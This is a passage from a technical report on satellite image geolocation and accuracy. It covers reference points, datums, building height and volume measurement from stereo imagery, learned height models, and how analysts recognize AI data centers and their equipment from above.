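*DSM Extraction and Evaluation from GeoEye-1 Stereo Imagery*, by Saldaña, Aguilar and colleagues, provides the cleanest test of surveyed points. They measured 120 points by GPS along 11 km of Spanish coast and set 69 aside as check points. With seven reference points and a constant shift, the horizontal RMSE at the check points was 0.39 m, equivalent to a CE90 of about 0.6 m. Using twelve points lowered the RMSE only to 0.38 m, and a physical camera model with 45 points reached 0.37 m.

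Heights were about as accurate. The team compared its surface models with airborne laser heights on 34 sports grounds. With seven points, the average difference was 0.12 m and the standard deviation 0.44 m. With 45 points, both were slightly worse. The team attributes this to points on roofs and other structures, where a small marking error can cause a large height error. A few well-chosen points on open ground are therefore more useful than dozens of mixed quality.

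*Accuracy Assessment of Digital Surface Models Based on WorldView-2 and ADS80 Stereo* (Hobi and Ginzler, 2012) describes a similar test with a WorldView-2 stereo pair covering almost 300 square kilometers near Zurich. The sensor models were corrected with ten reference points, measured by GPS to about 10 cm, and the reported RMSE is 0.56 m horizontally and 0.32 m vertically. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy. The 0.56 m is the average of the errors along the two horizontal axes, 0.45 m and 0.66 m, whereas the root of the sum of their squares is 0.80 m. More importantly, the errors were measured at the ten points used for the correction, not at separate check points.

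The study's independent test covers height only. Hobi and Ginzler surveyed 36 check points on sports fields and park lawns, of which about two dozen fell on cells that the software had matched successfully:

| Surface model | Usable check points | Median height error | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied sensor models | 24 | −3.63 m | 0.48 m |
| Corrected with ten reference points | 26 | −0.24 m | 0.22 m |

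The scatter here is a version of the standard deviation that is less affected by outliers. The uncorrected model was more than 3 m too low, but by nearly the same amount at every point, so a small correction removed most of the error.

Surveying reference points requires someone in the country with a GPS receiver, but that person doesn't have to enter the site. A WorldView-2 image is about 16 km wide, so it can include both the site and public road crossings a few kilometers away. A shift measured at those crossings also corrects the area inside the fence.

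#### An existing orthophoto and height model

If nobody can visit the site, the analyst can take coordinates from existing products. Software finds the same road crossings in the new image and in an orthophoto, takes their latitude and longitude from the orthophoto and their height from a height model, and uses these as reference points. Airbus similarly built a worldwide database of reference points from archived images by its SPOT 6 and 7 satellites, according to xyHt's *The Satellites with the Highest Spatial Resolution are also the Most Accurate*, a text sponsored by the company.

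The corrected image inherits the errors of the reference. Suppose the orthophoto is off by 3 m, the matching by 0.5 m, and the corrected sensor model has a remaining error of 0.5 m. If the three errors are independent and all stated in the same way, for instance as RMSE, they combine to

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 3.1\ \text{m}.$$

Halving both of the smaller errors only reduces the total to 3.0 m. Using more points from the same orthophoto doesn't help much either, because over a few kilometers most of an orthophoto's error is a shift that all its points share.

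A poor reference can make an image's position less accurate. Airbus states 5 m CE90 for its global basemap, a ready-made mosaic of satellite images. An analyst who shifts a Pléiades Neo image to fit that basemap may replace an error of 3.5 m with one of 5 m. It is better to weight each source by its accuracy. If the two errors are independent, the combined position has a CE90 of about 2.9 m.

Independent tests of such products are valuable because buyers often can't see how the vendor made them. Anderson, Nickeson and Policelli (2026), in *Vantor Precision3D DEM Product Quality Assessment Report*, tested one for NASA. Precision3D is a global height product computed from Vantor's own images. They compared it with airborne laser surveys at 52 sites in the United States and others in Senegal:

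| Product | Horizontal CE90, stated | Horizontal CE90, measured | Vertical LE90, stated | Vertical LE90, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface model | 3 m | 0.47 m | 3 m | 6.6 m |
| Terrain model | 3 m | 1.6 m | 3 m | 2.8 m |

The surface model's horizontal error was much smaller than stated, but its vertical error was more than twice the stated 3 m. The vertical error varied with land cover and exceeded 3 m for more than half of the cover types. In an image taken 25 degrees from the vertical, a height error of 6.6 m shifts a position by 3.1 m, so the benefit of the model's excellent horizontal accuracy is lost. Analysts should therefore take reference heights from open ground.

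Precision3D is available only to buyers. Anderson and colleagues received no description of the processing method and no list of the source images, so they couldn't review either. They also couldn't assess Vantor's own accuracy test, because the company didn't say how many ground points it had used or where they were.

The operator's design requirement for its WorldView Legion satellites is 1 m CE90 after processing with suitable height data, according to eoPortal's *WorldView Legion*.

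#### Satellite laser heights

NASA's ICESat-2 satellite measures ground heights with a laser along narrow tracks, and anyone can download the data. These heights can correct a surface model vertically. They provide little information about horizontal position, because each laser spot is more than 10 m wide and nothing in the optical image marks its center. On flat ground, a model that is 5 m too far east has the same heights as one in the right place.

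The vertical correction could still be large. The uncorrected model near Zurich was 3.63 m too low with a scatter of only 0.48 m, so a few good laser heights on flat fields would have removed most of that error. Correct heights also improve the position obtained from a single slanted image. The main limitation is coverage. The laser tracks may miss the site, and the analyst then has to use flat ground some distance away.

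#### Points from radar images

Radar satellites can locate features more accurately than optical ones because they measure distance. The instrument times the echo and uses the change in frequency caused by the satellite's motion, so a small pointing error hardly affects the result. Airbus gives a location accuracy of 0.1 m for its radar satellite TerraSAR-X, compared with 3.5 m CE90 for its optical images, meaning that 90% of points fall within 3.5 m of their true horizontal position.

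Bagheri and colleagues used TerraSAR-X images to correct WorldView-2 images of two German cities. They matched eight points by hand in Munich and six in Berlin, then calculated a constant shift. At about 30 other points in each city, they measured how far the optical image was from the radar image:

| City | RMSE before | RMSE after |
|---|---|---|
| Munich | 1.36 m | 0.92 m |
| Berlin | 0.87 m | 0.75 m |

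The improvement is real but modest, and both optical images were already much more accurate than stated. Neither city had precise ground points available, so the test measures agreement with the radar image. It could miss an error in the radar image's position or in the heights used.

This method is sensitive to height errors. A tall object leans away from the satellite in an optical image but towards it in a radar image. When a radar satellite looks down at 23 degrees from the vertical, as in Munich, a height error of 1 m moves the ground position by more than 2 m. Bagheri and colleagues used one average height for all the points in the correction, which is acceptable in a flat city but wouldn't be in hills. The two kinds of image also look so different that finding common points takes care. But for a remote site, radar gives precise positions without anyone having to visit.

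#### Bundle adjustment without any reference

Even when an analyst has only a set of images, bundle adjustment can align them with each other if the software can match features across all of them. This is hard when one image shows snow and another shows summer lawns.

Marí and colleagues tackled this problem with 30 areas of Omaha, Nebraska, each covered by 39 to 42 WorldView-3 images from different seasons. One neural network finds distinctive points in each image, and another matches them between images. The method saves work mainly by matching fewer pairs of images. A general-purpose image model scores how similar each pair looks, and the software selects similar pairs that together still connect all the images. This cut the average number of pairs per area from 807 to 198.

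To test the result, the team built a separate set of matches with a different point detector, using the image pairs that looked least alike. For each feature, they left out one image, calculated the ground position from the others, and measured how far the predicted pixel in the omitted image was from the actual one. They also calculated the ground position from every pair of images and measured how much the positions differed.

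| Method | Mean prediction error | Median spread of ground positions |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied sensor models | 1.94 pixels | 0.78 m |
| NASA's Ames Stereo Pipeline | 1.54 pixels | 0.63 m |
| The team's earlier program | 11.09 pixels | 3.95 m |
| The new program | 1.35 pixels | 0.56 m |

The earlier program left the images much worse aligned than no correction at all, because it made false matches between seasons. An analyst who runs a bundle adjustment should therefore compare the result with the original sensor models before using it. The new program's average error was 0.42 pixels on its own matches, less than a third of its error in the separate test. Part of that gap arises because the test used image pairs chosen for looking different, which makes features hard to pinpoint.

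### Why agreement between images doesn't prove position

The Omaha results are all about relative accuracy. However small the disagreements become, they don't reveal whether the whole stack is in the right place. For a small area, a linear formula can stand in for the sensor model. Image $i$ then shows ground point $X_j$ at the pixel

$$p_{ij} = A_i X_j + b_i,$$

where the matrix $A_i$ depends on the viewing direction and $b_i$ contains the shift. Now move every ground point by the same amount $t$, say 10 m east and 3 m up, and change each shift to $b_i - A_i t$. The new pixel is

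$$A_i(X_j + t) + b_i - A_i t = A_i X_j + b_i,$$

which is exactly the old one. Every image still agrees with every other, and no test that uses only the images can detect the move.

Reference points make it possible to choose between solutions that fit the images equally well. Huang and Qin minimize the total of two sums: the distances between measured and predicted pixels, and the distances between the reference points' calculated positions and their true coordinates. A shift in the solution that leaves the first sum unchanged increases the second.

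Without reference points, the images usually end up near the average position given by their original sensor models. If 40 images had independent errors of 2.3 m along each axis, which corresponds to 5 m CE90, their average would be off by about 0.4 m along each axis. Averaging would not reduce any additional bias that all the images shared, so a shared bias of 2 m would remain in full. An analyst can't tell from the images alone whether they share such a bias.

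### Check points need a separate source

Check points can have the same problem if they come from the same source as the reference points. Suppose an orthophoto lies 3 m too far north, and the analyst takes ten reference points and twenty check points from it. The correction moves the image 3 m north, the check points match, and the analyst reports an error of about half a meter. Holding points back tests whether the correction works between the reference points, but it can't reveal a shift in the orthophoto itself, whether accidental or deliberate.

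Check points should therefore come from a different source, such as a GPS survey or a map from another producer. Two products with different names may share a source, for instance when a basemap and a height model are made from the same satellite's images.

Saldaña and colleagues cite the usual rule that check points should be at least three times as accurate as the product's specification. If the errors are independent, a check point three times as accurate as the image raises the measured error by only about 5%, because $\sqrt{1 + 1/9} = 1.05$, while one that is only as accurate as the image raises it by 41%.

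Without ground points, an analyst can still test a correction by checking how well it predicts image points that weren't used to fit it, as in Omaha. Marí and colleagues treat this test as a fallback and independent ground points as the strongest evidence.

### Honest mistakes that look like bad satellites

Many large position errors have nothing to do with the satellite. They come from mixing coordinate systems, and the most common mix-up concerns height. Satellite sensor models normally use the height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical surface that approximates the shape of the Earth. Maps usually give the height above the geoid, the surface that mean sea level would follow if it continued under the land. The two are related by

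$$h_{\text{ellipsoid}} = H_{\text{sea level}} + N,$$

where $N$ is the height of the geoid above the ellipsoid. It ranges from about −106 m near India to about +85 m near New Guinea. If $N$ is 30 m and the analyst puts a sea-level height into the sensor model, a position from an image taken 25 degrees off vertical moves by 14 m.

Reference points can hide this mistake. If an analyst enters sea-level heights for all of them, the shifts absorb the constant difference and the fit looks excellent. The finished surface model is then labeled as ellipsoid heights but contains sea-level heights. The error becomes visible when somebody subtracts a terrain model with true ellipsoid heights, such as Precision3D, and a 12 m hall comes out 18 m below the ground. A height difference of tens of meters that is nearly constant across the whole area almost always means the datums don't match.

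The choice of geoid model matters much less than converting the heights at all. Saldaña and colleagues converted their heights with an older global model and with a newer one adapted for Spain, and the results differed by only a few centimeters. They point out that their strip of coast was small, so the two models could not diverge much.

Horizontal datums cause similar trouble. Some older national maps use datums that differ by more than 100 m from WGS84, the system used by GPS. Modern systems differ by less, but the gap can grow. The European system ETRS89 moves with the Eurasian plate, which drifts about 2.5 cm a year relative to the global system, so the two have separated by roughly 0.9 m since 1989. Saldaña and colleagues surveyed their reference points in ETRS89, and an image corrected with such points will also be in ETRS89. This isn't a problem as long as the analyst labels the result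 correctly and doesn't compare it with uncorrected images to the nearest half meter.

A declared latitude rounded to three decimal places of a degree can be off by 55 m, and the error may be larger if the declaration omits the datum. The analyst should also ask which point the coordinates describe, since the gate and the middle of a campus can be a kilometer apart.

Reference data also go out of date. Aguilar, Jiménez-Lao and Aguilar, in *Assessment of Stereo-Extracted DSM from WorldView-3 over Different Land Covers*, checked images from December 2020 against laser heights from September 2015. Five years may not matter on stable ground, but a data center campus can go from farmland to finished halls in that time. Near Zurich, Hobi and Ginzler compared satellite images from July 2010 with laser data from 2001 to 2003, some of it collected before the trees had leaves. They had to allow for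 both growth and season when interpreting the differences over forest and crops.

Products that merge images from many years are harder to use. Precision3D uses images from 2008 onwards and gives the buyer only the dates of the first and last image for each tile. A height taken from it at a construction site could be that of the old field, the leveled ground or the new building. Reference points are safer outside the site's fence, at old road crossings that look the same in the new image and in the reference.

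## Measuring the height and volume of buildings and earthworks

A building's height is the difference between its roof elevation and the ground elevation, so an offset shared by the whole surface model, like the one near Zurich, doesn't affect it. Most of the analyst's work is choosing which parts of the roof to compare with which parts of the ground.

### From a roof outline to a height

The measurement has four steps:

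1. Draw the outline of the roof at the roof's position in the surface model.
2. Shrink the outline by a few meters and take the median height of the cells inside it.
3. Mark open ground on several sides of the building and take its median height, or fit a sloping plane to it.
4. Subtract the ground height from the roof height.

The outline has to shrink because matching images patch by patch blurs the edges of roofs. The program that Hobi and Ginzler used near Zurich compared patches 13 pixels wide, or about 6.5 m on the ground. A patch centered just outside a wall still contains some roof, so the software may give the ground there the height of the roof. All three programs that Han and colleagues tested had this effect, making buildings wider than in the laser data. *Who sees the sea?* (2026), a study of sea views on Spain's Costa del Sol, shrank its outlines by 1 m before taking roof heights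 from lidar (laser scanning from an aircraft). Edges are less sharp in a satellite model than in lidar, so half a patch (about 3 m near Zurich) is a safer margin there.

A few bad cells barely change the median, but if cooling units cover 60% of a hall's roof, the median is the height of the units. The Spanish study used the 75th percentile, which on a flat roof would be the height of the units once they covered more than a quarter of it. In such cases, a histogram of the roof heights has two peaks, one for the roof and one for the units. The analyst can then report both heights and ask which one the owner's 12 m refers to.

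Ground height is usually best measured on paved ground 5 to 20 m from the building. The worst place to measure it is right against the wall, because one of the images may not show the ground there, it often lies in shadow, and the blurred roof edge raises it in the model. If the model puts the ground 1 m too high, the hall comes out 1 m too short. On a slope, the analyst also has to state which part of the wall the height applies to, because the wall of a 200 m hall on a 2% slope is 4 m taller at one end than at the other.

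If there is no open ground nearby, a global terrain model is a last resort. *Super-resolved digital terrain models for GEDI geolocation correction* (2026) describes FABDEM, a free model with 30 m cells from which software has removed trees and buildings. In a test at 12 places worldwide, its mean absolute error in urban areas was 1.12 m, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 m if the errors are normally distributed.

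### How precise the height is

Suppose the roof height has a standard deviation of 0.6 m and the ground height one of 0.4 m, and the two errors are independent. The height of the hall then has

$$\sigma_h = \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.72\ \text{m}, \qquad 1.645 \times 0.72 = 1.2\ \text{m},$$

so 90% of such measurements fall within 1.2 m of the true height. That is enough to tell a building with two 5 m storeys from one with three. The measurement would have to be off by more than 2.5 m to land on the wrong side of the midpoint, which happens about once in 4,000 cases if the errors follow a normal distribution. For halls of 12 m and 13 m, the midpoint is only 0.5 m away and the analyst would pick the wrong one 24% of the time. With FABDEM as the ground height, $\sigma_h$ rises to 1.5 m and the 90% range to 2.5 m either way.

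The number of storeys still has to be inferred from the height. On the Costa del Sol, heights estimated at 3 m per floor plus 1 m had a median difference of zero from lidar heights across 9,844 building parts, but 15% were off by more than one floor (3 m). An analyst who doesn't know how high the owner builds each storey should report the height without a floor count.

Whether an error affects the result depends on how much of it roof and ground share:

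| Error | Effect on roof minus ground |
|---|---|
| The whole model is too high or too low | Cancels |
| Slow waves or a slight tilt across the model | Mostly cancel if the ground is close to the roof |
| Random matching errors | Remain and combine as in the formula above |
| Roof and ground come from different products | The offset between the products remains in full |
| Ground too high beside the wall | Remains and makes the building too short |

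The largest error in a height model is often a constant offset, which cancels when ground height is subtracted from roof height. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *DEM Extraction from WorldView-3 Stereo-Images and Accuracy Evaluation*, tested images of Yi Mountain in China without reference points and found that heights were 1.61 m too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 m.

Waves are harder to notice. Loghin, Otepka and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy Analysis of Digital Elevation Models from very High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, found them in surface models of Allentsteig, Austria, running along the satellite's path. Their amplitude was about 1.5 pixels and their wavelength about 1.5 km for WorldView-3 and 4.5 km for Pléiades. Over a short distance $d$, a wave of amplitude $A$ and wavelength $L$ changes the height by at most

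$$\Delta z \approx \frac{2\pi A d}{L}.$$

For WorldView-3, this gives 0.2 m between a roof and ground 100 m away. Two points 750 m apart can differ by 0.9 m, so the analyst should measure the ground next to each hall rather than use one ground height for the whole campus.

Comparing two dates adds the errors of two measurements. If each height has a standard deviation of 0.72 m, the change between them has

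$$\sigma_\Delta = \sqrt{2} \times 0.72 = 1.02\ \text{m}, \qquad 1.645 \times 1.02 = 1.7\ \text{m}.$$

A hall that seems to have grown by 1 m may not have changed. Even with a threshold of 1.7 m, one unchanged hall in ten will trigger a false alarm, so an analyst who watches 50 halls should expect about five per comparison.

On open ground, smaller changes are detectable. Loghin and colleagues aligned their Pléiades and WorldView-3 models on stable terrain and put the limit for detecting change at 0.50 m. The scatter was 0.43 m by a measure that largely ignores outliers, but the root-mean-square difference was 1.15 m. The 0.50 m limit is therefore closer to one standard deviation than to a 90% limit.

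### Measured accuracy by surface

The 0.6 m and 0.4 m figures above are assumptions. Errors measured in published tests could replace them, but these range from about 0.3 m to almost 7 m. *Evaluation of Pleiades-1A Triplet on Trento Testfield* (Poli, Remondino and colleagues, 2013), which compared surface models of an Italian city with lidar, reports the largest errors.

| Surface | Images and site | Reference | RMSE | Test by |
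|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, smooth ground | Three WorldView-3 images, Allentsteig | Lidar | 0.37 m | Loghin and colleagues |
| Open, smooth ground | Three Pléiades images, Allentsteig | Lidar | 0.96 m | Loghin and colleagues |
| Sports fields and lawns | WorldView-2 pair, near Zurich | GPS points | 0.33 m | Hobi and Ginzler |
| Built-up areas | WorldView-2 pair, near Zurich | Manual measurements in aerial images | 2.06 m | Hobi and Ginzler |
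| Built-up areas | WorldView-2 pair, near Zurich | Lidar, seven to nine years older | 4.18 m | Hobi and Ginzler |
| Houses, towers, roads and trees | Five WorldView-3 pairs, San Fernando, Argentina | Lidar | 1.48 to 1.94 m | Han and colleagues |
| Dense city districts | Three Pléiades images, Trento | Lidar | 6.1 to 6.7 m | Poli and colleagues |

The choice of satellite explains only a small part of this range. The Austrian figures cover only smooth open ground, about a third of the area, with no roofs, walls or trees. Loghin and colleagues selected this ground by keeping only places where the lidar surface was within 10 cm of bare earth. They had also corrected the images with dozens of reference points. Aligning the finished models to the lidar terrain reduced the errors further, to 0.24 m for WorldView-3 and 0.61 m for Pléiades.

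In Trento, the comparison included everything in three city districts. The median error was 0.25 m or less in each, so the models had little overall bias. The RMSE was high because some cells had very large errors, up to almost 55 m. Poli and colleagues attribute these errors to streets hidden between buildings, two churches with roofs too uniform to match, trees missing from the lidar model, and construction between the two dates. The last two causes have little to do with the quality of the satellite heights. An overhead image, which this set lacked, might have reduced the errors in the hidden streets.

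A simple calculation shows why a figure for open ground doesn't apply to a roof edge. Take a flat-roofed hall 200 m long, 60 m wide and 12 m tall, and suppose the model makes it 1 m too wide on every side. The heights in this extra strip are wrong by the full 12 m. The strip makes up only 524 of the 12,524 square meters that the model shows as roof, but it produces an RMSE of

$$12\ \text{m} \times \sqrt{524/12{,}524} = 2.5\ \text{m},$$

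even if every height on the real roof is perfect. Quoting 0.37 m for a cell on that edge would understate the error by a factor of more than 30.

The measured error also depends on the reference data. Near Zurich, the same surface model had twice the error against lidar as against manual measurements. The lidar was years older, and Hobi and Ginzler compared the highest values in 10 m windows, not matching points. The manual measurements came from aerial photographs taken the same summer, but repeated measurements in the same survey program scattered by 1.2 m. The study also excluded errors larger than three times the RMSE, which lowered both error figures.

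The choice of software had a smaller effect. The three programs that Han and colleagues ran on the same images differed by at most 0.46 m. All three made large errors at building edges and in vegetation.

Companies advertise smaller errors. In EOmag, the mapping company PhotoSat and the satellite operator DigitalGlobe claimed an RMSE of 0.15 m for WorldView-3 heights, checked against lidar over 88 square kilometers of southeastern California. The vendors ran this test themselves and gave no separate figure for buildings. At Yi Mountain, Hu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.62 m at 7,256 lidar points.

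The height error in the middle of a large roof is probably closer to the open-ground results than to the city-wide ones, provided the roof has enough texture to match between images. A nearby building of known height is a better guide. If the analyst measures it in the same images with the same procedure, the error should be similar to that of the hall.

### Small objects come out too low

Loghin, Otepka-Schremmer and Pfeifer (2020), in *Potential of Pléiades and WorldView-3 Tri-Stereo DSMs to Represent Heights*, tested how much of a small object's height appears in a surface model. They compared the model heights of 50 vehicles, 100 trees and 100 buildings with heights measured manually in the same satellite images. Objects about 12 pixels across typically had half their true height in the model. Objects had to be 15 to 30 pixels across for the model to show 90% of their height, or roughly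 5 to 9 m for WorldView-3 and 11 to 21 m for Pléiades.

A truck 10 m long and 3.5 m tall came out 2.9 m tall in the WorldView-3 model and about 1 m tall in the Pléiades model. Both models underestimate the height mainly because the matching software tends to produce smooth surfaces, which flattens small objects into their surroundings. Averaging more models made in the same way won't remove this error, because it lowers nearly every small object. Texture also affects the measured height. A large tree came out 14 m tall in June but only 4 m in April, when it had no leaves.

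A guardhouse or a single generator may therefore look much lower than it is, or not appear in the height model at all. An analyst can mark the object's top by hand in each image and calculate where the lines of sight meet. In the study, the estimated error of these manual heights was 0.31 m for WorldView-3 and 1.36 m for Pléiades, whose images had larger pixels and a narrower angle between them. For the smallest buildings, the Pléiades uncertainty was as much as 68% of the height, so those percentages are rough.

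Object size also helps explain why another Pléiades test, in Athens, which the study cites, had an RMSE of only 1.17 m. That test used a set of GPS heights as its reference, whereas the Trento comparison covered every narrow street and roof edge.

### Checking a height with shadows and lean

The analyst also needs a check that doesn't depend on matching, in case the stereo height comes from a false match. *BuildMamba* (2026), a paper on heights from single images, mentions shadows as one established method. Solving the earlier shadow formula for the height, with a shadow of length $s$ on level ground and the sun at elevation $e$, gives

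$$h = s \tan e .$$

The sun's elevation can be calculated from the time and place of the image. In Trento it was 51.8 degrees, so a 12 m hall would cast a shadow of 9.4 m, or about 13 Pléiades pixels. Misjudging the shadow's length by one pixel would change the estimated height by 0.9 m. With the sun at 20 degrees, the shadow would be 33 m long and the same mistake would change the estimate by only 0.3 m.

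But long shadows are more sensitive to slopes. If the ground falls away from the building at an angle $\beta$ along the shadow, the correct formula is

$$h = s\,(\tan e - \tan\beta).$$

Ignoring a 3% slope adds 0.3 m to the estimated height of the 12 m hall at the Trento sun angle and 1.1 m when the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon.

The analyst has to measure from the foot of a corner to the tip of that corner's shadow, along the direction of the sunlight. Measuring straight out from the wall usually gives too short a distance. The shadow may fall on a truck or another roof, and a parapet at the edge of the roof lengthens the shadow.

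The lean of a building in a slanted image gives another height. If the roof is displaced by $d$ from the foot of the wall and the line of sight is $\theta$ from the vertical at the site,

$$h = \frac{d}{\tan\theta}.$$

Measuring a building's height from its lean works badly in images taken from nearly overhead. With 0.3 m pixels, a one-pixel error changes the measured height by 1.7 m when the view is 10 degrees from vertical and by 0.5 m at 30 degrees. The analyst should measure the lean in the original image or in one projected onto a level plane, because an orthophoto made with a surface model no longer shows it.

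The angle itself can cause trouble, because some metadata give it at the satellite instead of at the site. The Earth's curvature makes the angle at the site larger:

$$\sin\theta_{\text{site}} = \left(1 + \frac{H}{R}\right)\sin\theta_{\text{satellite}},$$

where $H$ is the satellite's height and $R$ the Earth's radius. For the most slanted Trento image, about 17.5 degrees at the satellite becomes 19.4 degrees on the ground. Using the smaller angle would turn a 12 m hall into one of 13.5 m.

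Fences, trees or equipment often hide the foot of the wall. In that case the analyst can measure from the roof corner to the tip of its shadow, a distance of

$$L = h\sqrt{\cot^2 e + \tan^2\theta - 2\cot e\,\tan\theta\cos\psi},$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the compass directions of the sun and the satellite. When both are on the same side of the building, lean and shadow point the same way and the distance becomes short, which makes the result less precise.

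If the standard deviation is 0.72 m for the stereo height and 0.9 m for the shadow height, a difference of more than 1.9 m between the two heights is outside the 90% range and worth rechecking. Agreement makes a false match unlikely, but it doesn't rule out false metadata or a roof built to hide what is below it.

### Volumes of buildings, heaps and excavations

To get a volume, the analyst adds up the heights of all cells above a base surface. If cell $i$ has length $l_i$, width $w_i$ and height $h_i$,

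$$V = \sum_i l_i\, w_i\, h_i .$$

The volume of a flat-roofed building is its footprint times its height. The footprint should come from the image rather than the height model, whose blurred edges would add 4% to the volume in the example above. For a spoil heap, the analyst measures the volume above the ground as it was before the heap existed. For an excavation, the analyst subtracts the later surface model from the earlier one.

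*Automatic Stockpile Volume Monitoring using Multi-view Stereo from SkySat Imagery* (Marí, de Franchis and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on coal heaps at the Richards Bay terminal in South Africa. Planet's small SkySat satellites took the images on 43 dates between January and July 2020, with pixels of about 0.72 m. The positions in the supplied sensor models were only accurate to about 30 m. The team had no reference points, so it aligned the images from each date with each other and then shifted the height models from different dates to match. Aligning the images reduced the disagreement between overlapping height models from a few meters to tens of centimeters.

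The terminal is flat, so the study used a level plane as the ground and set it at the 25th percentile of all heights. To exclude noise and cranes, it counted only areas that changed over time, and only heights between 3 and 30 m. The 3 m minimum was reasonable for coal heaps, but it would remove a layer of spoil 2 m thick.

The volumes followed the terminal's own stock records closely, with differences typically below 0.3 million tonnes. The team converted volume to weight using a line fitted to 85% of the data, which gave 1.02 tonnes per cubic meter plus a constant of 0.3 million tonnes. Because the fit absorbs any constant bias in the volumes, the test is better evidence that satellites can track changes in a stockpile than that the total volume is right. An analyst without the owner's records can't make this correction.

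Small height biases matter so much because they apply to every cell. If a surface model is 0.3 m too high over 20,000 square meters, the volume is wrong by

$$0.3\ \text{m} \times 20{,}000\ \text{m}^2 = 6{,}000\ \text{m}^3 .$$

Random errors affect the volume far less. With 1 m cells and independent errors of 0.5 m, the volume over the same area would be off by about 70 cubic meters. Neighboring cells usually share part of their error, but even if all cells in each 10 m square had the same error, the volume would be off by about 700 cubic meters.

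For an excavation covering 20,000 square meters, a bias of 6,000 cubic meters is 6% of the volume if it is 5 m deep and 60% if it is 0.5 m deep. The analyst can reduce the bias by aligning the two surface models on undisturbed ground around the site. In Allentsteig, the Pléiades and WorldView-3 models differed by 1.35 m on average before alignment and by 0.02 m afterwards. Over 20,000 square meters, those differences would produce volume errors of 27,000 and 400 cubic meters, respectively.

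The steep sides of an excavation hide part of its floor, and standing water has little texture to match between images. Digging also loosens soil, so a spoil heap normally has a larger volume than the hole it came from.

### Heights from learned patterns

Newer programs learn to estimate heights by training on places that have both satellite images and lidar data. The reliability of their results depends on which step the program has learned.

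In *Diachronic Stereo Matching for Multi-Date Satellite Imagery* (2026), software predicts which pixels match between images from different dates. It then searches for the height that best fits each match under the two sensor models, so the height still comes from triangulation. An analyst can project the resulting point back into both images and check whether it lands on the same roof corner.

*Sat3R* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on learning. The researchers started with Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates distances in ordinary photographs, and trained it further on satellite images from a 2019 research contest. For each pixel, the correct answer was the distance along the line of sight from a plane above the site to the surface in the reference height model. The trained model estimates depth separately in each image, and other software combines the estimates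 into a surface model.

The team tested it on six scenes from Jacksonville and Omaha that it had kept out of training:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| SatDN, fitted to each scene separately | 1.44 m | 5 h 36 min |
| Sat3R | 2.82 m | about 1 min |
| VGGT, without satellite training | 4.11 m | about 1.5 min |
| AnySplat, without satellite training | 4.21 m | about 1.5 min |
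| Depth Anything 3, without satellite training | 4.37 m | about 1.5 min |
| Depth Anything V2, without satellite training | 4.59 m | about 1.5 min |

Sat3R's average error was about twice SatDN's, although Yang and colleagues call its accuracy competitive. Sat3R's error ranged from 0.78 m in one Omaha scene to 5.37 m in one Jacksonville scene. An appendix also gives 3.13 m for what appears to be the same setting. All six scenes come from the same contest data as the training images, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform in a desert or with another satellite.

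*SatSplatDiff* (2026) is slower and reports average errors below 1 m against lidar, including on buildings. It represents a site as many small, soft blobs fitted to satellite images from several directions, then refines the result with a generative model. Images of the site constrain these heights much more than in single-image methods. The generative model can still add a sharp edge that appears in none of the images, so the analyst should also check the heights from before the refinement.

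Global datasets are usually based on much less information. In *GlobalBuildingAtlas*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated heights for 2.68 billion buildings from PlanetScope images with 3 m pixels. They trained their model on lidar from developed countries, with none from Africa. The RMSE ranged from 1.5 m to 8.9 m depending on the continent. Most of the images date from 2019, so most halls built since then are missing.

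According to Zhu and colleagues, Microsoft's dataset covers 1.4 billion buildings but has heights for only about 20% of them. Google's has 4 m cells and yearly data from 2016 to 2023, but mainly covers the Global South. Older global maps average heights over cells 90 to 250 m wide, which would mix a data hall's height with that of its parking lot.

*BuildMamba* calls estimating height from a single image a "fundamentally ill-posed problem", because one view from nearly overhead fits many possible heights. A trained model bases its estimate on the heights of similar-looking buildings in its training data. If half of the large white roofs in that data were 8 m high and half were 16 m, a model trained to minimize squared error would predict about 12 m for all of them. That would match an owner's declared height of 12 m, even though none of the buildings had that height.

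A height triangulated from a stereo pair can also be wrong, but its error depends on the pixel size, the viewing angle and the quality of the image match, all of which another analyst can check. When a trained model estimates the height, the error figure is an average from other places, and the disputed building may be unlike any in the training data. A second model doesn't help much if it was trained on the same lidar data. These models are useful for finding tall buildings in a large region, and analysts can then measure the few that matter with stereo pairs.

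## Recognizing a data center and following its construction

Analysts identify a data center by the equipment around the building and on top of it, because a height measurement doesn't show what the building is for. A hall 200 m long and 12 m tall may hold servers or furniture under much the same roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the power grid.

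A Federation of American Scientists study describes in detail how such equipment looks from above. Its author, a trained image analyst, also labeled images for Epoch AI, so the study's list is not independent of Epoch AI's. The study examines two sites closely and gives no error rate, so it can't show how often an analyst using its list would mistake a factory for a data center.

### Signs and look-alikes

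| Feature | Appearance from above | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, usually with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse, which has trucks and loading areas along its edges but little other equipment |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular clusters with large round fan openings | Other cooling equipment with large fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes, each with a grid of small fans | Generators, if the image is too coarse to show the fans |
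| Backup generators | Thin, pale boxes without fans, evenly spaced along the hall | Chillers or storage containers |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers, thin steel frames and metal bars | A switchyard, which has no transformers |
| Gas turbines | Larger units in neat rows, with round exhaust stacks and square air filters | Backup generators |

Most of these features are recognizable at a GSD of 50 cm, but the fans vary a lot in size. At a Google data center in Omaha, each cooling tower has two fans 5.5 m across, or 11 pixels at that GSD. The small fans on chillers often aren't visible at that resolution, so a row of chillers can look like a row of generators.

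Each of these signs also appears at other kinds of sites. Hospitals have backup generators, cold stores have cooling units on the roof, and steelworks have substations. A substation beside a data hall may also serve a different customer. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists identified the main hall largely by its size and the equipment around it, because many buildings have a similar white roof. The local utility had already marked two of the site's three substations on a Google Earth image, which confirmed part of this interpretation.

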